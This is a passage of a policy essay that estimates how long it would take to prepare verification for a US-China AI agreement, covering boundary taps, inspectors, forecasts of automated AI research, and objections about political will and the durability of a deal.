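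Companies could capture the inspectorate more quietly by offering its staff better jobs. Higher pay would help prevent this, as would a two-year ban on departing staff working for inspected companies. A long ban would put off some of the best engineers, so the inspectorate may have to keep paying former staff until it ends. The inspectorate could also assign inspectors to sites by lottery and occasionally send a second team to repeat an inspection without seeing the first team's report.

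Most of these dangers come from powers that a preparatory body would not need. It could train people, write manuals and run exercises at sites that volunteer, with no right to enter any other building or see a company's secrets without permission. The right of entry would begin only when both governments activated an agreement. A body without powers might still try to prolong its existence, so its mandate could end after five years unless both governments renewed it.

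## Working out the schedule and when to start

The activation delay depends mostly on how much of the work has to happen in order. A factory cannot make a device until engineers have designed it, but a parliament can pass an access law while the design work is under way. Project planners use the term "critical path" for the sequence of dependent steps that takes the longest, and the whole job cannot finish faster than that sequence.

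### A worked example

Every duration in this example is an assumption, because nobody has yet carried out these steps for an AI agreement.

| Step | Assumed time | Can begin |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 months | At once |
| Security testing | 4 months | After design |
| Production | 4 months | After security testing |
| Access law | 12 months | At once |
| Recruiting and training | 9 months | At once |
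| Installation | 4 months | After production, the law and training |

Installation has to wait for finished devices, for a law that lets crews into private buildings, and for trained people. The delay D is therefore the longest of those three chains plus the installation itself:

D = max(12 + 4 + 4, 12, 9) + 4 = 24 months

The devices take 20 months, so they determine when checking can start. If the design takes a month longer than planned, checking starts a month later. The law could take eight months longer than planned without delaying the start.

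If governments finish everything except installation before the political decision, the delay falls to 4 months. The other 20 months of work then come before the decision, so somebody has to pay for that work without knowing whether there will be an agreement.

Preparing only the devices achieves much less:

| Device work finished before the decision | Delay if the law and staff are also ready | Delay if work on the law and staff has not begun |
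|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 24 months |
| Design | 12 months | 16 months |
| Design and testing | 8 months | 16 months |
| Design, testing and production | 4 months | 16 months |

A government that buys devices but doesn't prepare the law cannot shorten its schedule below 16 months. Once it has a design, testing and producing the devices early saves no time, because the crews would still be waiting for permission to enter. Having a law and trained staff but no design also saves no time.

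Some steps could overlap. Baker and colleagues suggest running pilots first, then attacks by world-class testers, then manufacturing, but they chose this order mainly to make good use of organisations with little time to spare. In an emergency, factories could start production while the testers were still at work, which would cut the delay from 24 months to 20. If the testers then found a serious flaw, the factories would have to start again. That would waste money, but checking would begin no later than if the factories had waited for the tests to finish. Boundary taps are cheap enough that a government in a crisis should take that risk.

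The example also assumes that engineers know on the first day what the devices will have to verify. For Shih and colleagues, turning governance goals into concrete, checkable claims is a separate task. The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI shows how much that task can involve. TechRadar points out that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

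Even simple arrangements take time to start. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to open in late September needs no inspectors and no equipment in data centres. It was still not operating seven weeks later, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and senior officials were relying on direct contact with each other.

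### How far AI could advance during the delay

If a capability doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) during a delay of D months. Forecasters most often measure capability by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

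Estimates of the doubling time vary. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives figures of 4 and 4.5 months. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, gives 7 months for software development and 5 for cybersecurity.

| Delay | Growth if T = 4 months | Growth if T = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 64 times | About 11 times |
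| 16 months | 16 times | About 5 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | About 2.2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | About 1.5 times |

Suppose that on the day of the decision the best model can do tasks that take a person one working day. If that length doubles every 4 months, a prepared verifier would begin checking when models could do tasks of two working days, and an unprepared verifier when they could do tasks of 64 working days, or about three months.

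These factors describe the length of tasks. A model that can handle tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous, since the harm it could do also depends on its skills, its safeguards and who controls it. The size of a gain may also be a poor guide to its importance, since even a small one might matter enormously if it let AI systems run research without people. The starting point is uncertain too, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

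In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the measure badly overstates what AI can do in real work. Using figures Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The 16-minute figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

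A fixed gap of that kind would not change the table. If real tasks were always 33 times shorter than benchmark tasks, both would double at the same rate, and real work would reach any given length about five doublings later, which is 20 months if T is 4 and 35 months if T is 7. Naam's more serious objection is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If he is right, T is longer for real research than for tests, and fewer doublings happen during a given delay.

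Evidence from Anthropic points the other way. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company and estimated that its models' scores on an internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says the rate rose from roughly 15 points a year to 29.

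Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on a similar public index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the rule also held for Anthropic's index, the doubling time would be 4 months at 15 points a year and about 2 months at 29 points a year. At the faster rate, the time horizon would grow about 3,000-fold during a 24-month delay and nearly 4-fold during a 4-month delay. The 3,000-fold figure is too far outside the range anyone has tested to be a basis for planning, but it shows that a doubling time measured over past years may be too long for the years ahead.

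The formula also assumes that neither side slows down while it waits. An interim deal that both sides mostly kept would reduce the growth.

### Counting back to a start date

If all the preparatory work in the example began in January 2027, it would end around August 2028. Crews would need another four months, so checking could begin around December 2028 if governments had decided by the end of August.

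| Political decision at the start of | Delay if preparation begins in January 2027 | Delay if preparation begins with the decision |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 18 months | 24 months |
| January 2028 | 12 months | 24 months |
| September 2028 | 4 months | 24 months |
| January 2030 | 4 months | 24 months |

Until the preparations are complete, each month of work before the decision takes one month off the delay. Preparation is therefore useful even if a crisis interrupts it. If the parties agreed in January 2028, the engineers would already have a finished design, the law would already have passed, and the wait would be one year instead of two.

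Governments would have had to start in January 2026 to have this system checking data centres by the end of 2027. The timing matters because several forecasters now expect AI to take over most AI research in 2027.

### Fast and slow forecasts

The most prominent fast forecast comes from members of AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive at some point in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They based the forecast on several methods:

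| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their own model, fitted to the current speed-up from AI | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
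| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

All these dates fall before December 2028, but they are not independent. Most depend on data from Anthropic, and METR's study of the company influenced the group more than anything else. METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration but stressed that this was a guess. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), the figure the group uses. According to Naam, Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the public report, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these unlikely to change the main result.

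The AI commentator thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, warned the prime minister in a letter of 30 November, reported by Inc. Russia, that automated research could greatly speed up progress as early as 2027, but said nobody knows when or by how much. Progress could be slower if computing power or new training data runs short, or if AI systems can't interpret ambiguous results.

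Naam gives the best evidence for slower progress. An AI that succeeds reliably only on 16-minute tasks seems a long way from replacing a research team. Yet the institute's letter also noted that the average OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour workdays of AI work each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. The two figures are compatible, since one person can hand out many short tasks and correct the failures. But they suggest different answers about how soon that person becomes unnecessary, and neither settles the question.

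The forecasts are unstable. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. Even in his version of the model at that time, the speed-up that the group now infers for November had less than a 4% chance. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they no longer wanted to rely on time horizons, because nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

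A government cannot adjust a 24-month project to forecasts that move by about a year in three months, but it can test a start date against many possible dates for the political decision. Suppose the decision is equally likely to come in any month from 2027 to 2029. If preparation starts in January 2027, the average delay between the decision and being ready is about 10 months. If it starts in January 2028, the average is about 16 months, because the decision might come before anything is ready. With no preparation, the delay is always 24 months.

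Starting the longest step late delays everything, whereas a short step can start late with little harm, so there is a case for starting the slowest steps first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends an early start especially for mechanisms that need "serial time", meaning time for steps that have to follow one another.

If the fast forecasts are right, though, the slow steps cannot finish in time and only quick ones will help. Here is what might be ready if each kind of work began in January 2027, using the historical record for inspectors, the worked example for boundary taps, and the estimates in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* for the rest:

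| Preparation | Time needed | Could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors for site visits | 2 to 7 months | March to August 2027 |
| Boundary taps | 24 months | End of 2028 |
| Secure processors and enclosures added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | 2028 to 2030 |
| New, more secure chips in place of most old ones | 2 to 5 years | 2029 to 2032 |

thezvi's test for any plan is that it should neither assume more time than 2027 allows nor fail if the crucial events come later. Governments can meet that test by starting the inspectors and the taps together. The two jobs compete for money but hardly for people, since an investigator who can trace chip sales would not be designing optical receivers anyway.

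### Whether advanced tools can wait

According to the scramble timetable, much of today's research on verification is badly timed, because an emergency would bring far more money and staff, and officials would not trust unfamiliar devices at first. Under the timetable, specialists would therefore leave elaborate hardware and cryptographic proofs until an interim deal is in force, and work now on what officials could use immediately: chip accounting, satellite and thermal monitoring, inspection procedures, and a memo for the emergency meeting.

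Whether this is right depends on which steps money can shorten. Assume that an unlimited budget could reduce each stage of the device work only to the following minimum:

| Stage | Normal time | Minimum with unlimited money | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 months | 5 months | Engineers must build and try one version before improving it |
| Security testing | 4 months | 3 months | A system must run for months to reveal its false alarms |
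| Production | 4 months | 1 month | More factories can share the work |
| Installation | 4 months | 1 month | Each site can have its own crew |

These minimums are guesses, but the differences between them are plausible, because adding factories would speed up production of the boxes while adding test sites would not shorten a three-month trial. On these figures, unlimited money would cut the delay from 24 months to 10 if governments also sped up the law and the training. That is still more than three times the length of the three-month interim deal.

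If engineers had finished design and testing beforehand, the same emergency budget would produce and install the devices in 2 months, within the interim deal. Stockpiling the devices would save only one more month. So the author's argument works well for production, which governments can pay for late, but poorly for design and testing, which account for 8 of the 10 months that extra money cannot eliminate.

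The essay's model is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use, and it fits this division. The government paid factories to make doses while trials were still running, but the trials took months, and scientists had been developing some of the underlying technology for years. For verification, a tested design would be the equivalent of that earlier science. Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration on an existing data hall that only serves finished models. He also wants engineers to check whether factories could make enough taps and optical switches within a realistic deployment time, since the assumption that production is easy to speed up is untested.

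Recruiting many people suddenly would strain the experienced staff. If 100 experienced people had to train 10,000 new ones, each would have 100 trainees while also doing the most difficult work. AI systems might do part of the design, but they would be most useful when AI was advancing fastest, and a country would have good reason to distrust verification software written by a rival's AI.

Governments also differ in what they can do quickly. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of *Plan A*, argues that state capacity is specific to particular tasks and that fear does not make a state more capable at all of them. China can direct companies and build infrastructure fast, but is much less suited to independent audits or honest disclosure of work linked to its military. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise, but less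 power to reorganise companies' data centres at short notice. An emergency budget in China might therefore produce devices quickly but lawful, credible inspections slowly, which is a reason not to postpone the access rules and joint exercises.

### Whether political will is the real constraint

A more basic objection is that Washington and Beijing lack the will to reach an agreement, so equipment would solve the wrong problem. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable accords to take the two countries a long time. They point out that the leading AI companies do not yet supply the information that even an incident channel would need, and that bills requiring them to report it have stalled in Congress.

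The critical path can include this objection. Suppose that after the decision in principle the parties need N months to negotiate the terms, and that crews can install nothing until they finish. The delay is then N or the remaining preparation, whichever is longer, plus 4 months:

| Negotiation | Delay with preparation complete | Delay with no preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 months | 24 months |
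| 18 months | 22 months | 24 months |
| 36 months | 40 months | 40 months |

If talks take three years, as those on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did, all the equipment could be designed and built in that time. Advance preparation is useful when a deal suddenly comes together faster than equipment can be developed, as it did over Syria's chemical weapons in 2013. Nobody knows how likely a similar rush is for AI, but a lack of equipment would do the most damage in that case.

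Friedman's more fundamental objection, beyond slow negotiation, is that a shared danger does not settle who keeps the technological lead, who sees frontier research or who inspects sites linked to the military. *Plan A* would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Better monitoring cannot solve this if no division of the benefits is acceptable to both governments.

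China may not feel that it needs a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique of the plan, notes that the American lead in AI models is only about eight months, while China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. A rising power that does not expect to lose might not accept very invasive inspections. In reply, one of the plan's authors accepted that this would significantly weaken the case for Chinese interest, but added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind usually does.

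The best answer to these objections is that verification makes an agreement easier to accept. Harack and colleagues argue that work done now can reduce the cost of future checks and the security concerns they raise, and so influence what is politically possible later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that effective verification could help bring about agreements, as it has before. A president who hears that inspections would expose the country's best models has an easy reason to refuse. That reason is weaker if engineers from both countries have already shown that a tap leaks nothing important, though Friedman's reasons, which concern power, would remain.

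The lack of political will is a good argument against expensive preparation, such as storing billions of dollars' worth of internal taps, but a weak one against cheap preparation, such as a small team's work on a tested design. Friedman himself calls verification research a sensible investment.

### Why states would keep the deal

Friedman also objects that monitoring can reveal a violation but does not give a state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. The planners at AI Futures Project seem to agree that monitoring cannot guarantee continued acceptance. By Friedman's account, they estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement in *Plan A* would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

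Verification gives the other side time to respond before a cheat gains a decisive advantage. The value of that time depends on what the parties have agreed to do with it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds *Plan A* badly incomplete on this point. The plan describes how each country could see, and if necessary destroy, the other's computing power, but gives no procedure for settling disputes before a country resorts to destroying it. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents bargain and threaten each other over a Chinese discovery. The critique contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are meant to produce different results than a contest of strength would.

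The critique also compares AI with nuclear deterrence. Both sides know that radar can detect a missile launch. With AI, the equivalent signal might be a panel of experts disagreeing about whether a new training method is dangerous. The plan's author replied that research transparency would be a big improvement even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose, and invited better proposals.

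Dispute rules cost little to draft and need no factory, so they are an obvious early step. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and a notice period before withdrawal. The notice period could be tied to the monitoring. If a party needed six months to switch its declared chips to forbidden training, six months' notice would let the other side react before the first party gained much, provided the monitors stayed in place until the notice period ended.

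### The cost of preparing too early

If governments prepare and no agreement comes, they will have wasted some money. Stocking boundary taps for 100 sites and replacing a quarter of them each year would cost about $200 million over five years, about 0.02% of the value of the data centres. Doing the same for internal taps would cost roughly $4.5 billion to $32 billion, so governments should wait to produce those until an agreement is close.

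Skilled people are scarcer than money, and so few work on the technology that a team spending two years on the wrong device would be a serious loss. Preparing openly may also prompt a state to hide chips before anyone counts them, so chip records should be in place before any public announcement that an agreement is near. Officials could also use unfinished tools as an excuse to refuse a modest deal now because a better-verified one might be possible in 2029.

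Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm, which makes their test for preparatory policies useful. They want any such policy to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible damage, to let existing AI spread as fast as possible, and to be cheap or useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It should also not penalise the more careful laboratories and countries, or create a regulator that someone could easily misuse. A tested design for boundary taps and a trained team that has no powers until an agreement begins both easily meet these conditions, but a permanent agency able to shut down data centres would not.

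They also identify a risk of preparing too late that the growth formula leaves out. They warn that without better verification, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it. A verifier that cannot tell forbidden research from ordinary use can only enforce a limit on both, so even companies that dislike regulation have a reason to want more precise verification tools.

### An interim deal as cover

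An interim deal could slow development while governments get the devices ready. With a doubling time of 4 months, a 24-month delay would allow growth of 64 times. If the deal halved the pace of progress, that would fall to 8 times. The deal could therefore be worth having even if it had gaps.

Three-month deals would be hard to sustain for 24 months, because that would take eight in a row, with seven renewals. If each renewal had a 90% chance of success, the whole series would have a 48% chance. A 4-month delay would need one renewal, and a 2-month delay would need none. Each extension would also give a cheat more time to build a hidden project under weak checks.

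The United States could cover a short delay without any deal by stopping first and relying on its lead. Fist and colleagues put that lead at about 8 months, which would cover a delay of 4 months but not 10 or 24. They think tighter export controls, better protection of models and other measures might extend it to more than two years. But China would see most of these measures as hostile, and taking them could make the eventual agreement harder to negotiate.

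Governments also need to prepare for an interim deal, struck before the verification devices are ready. Fist and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the work of certifying compliance, so the agencies need to know beforehand where the other side keeps its chips. If a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, those agencies and any inspectors the two governments have trained will be the only means of verification.
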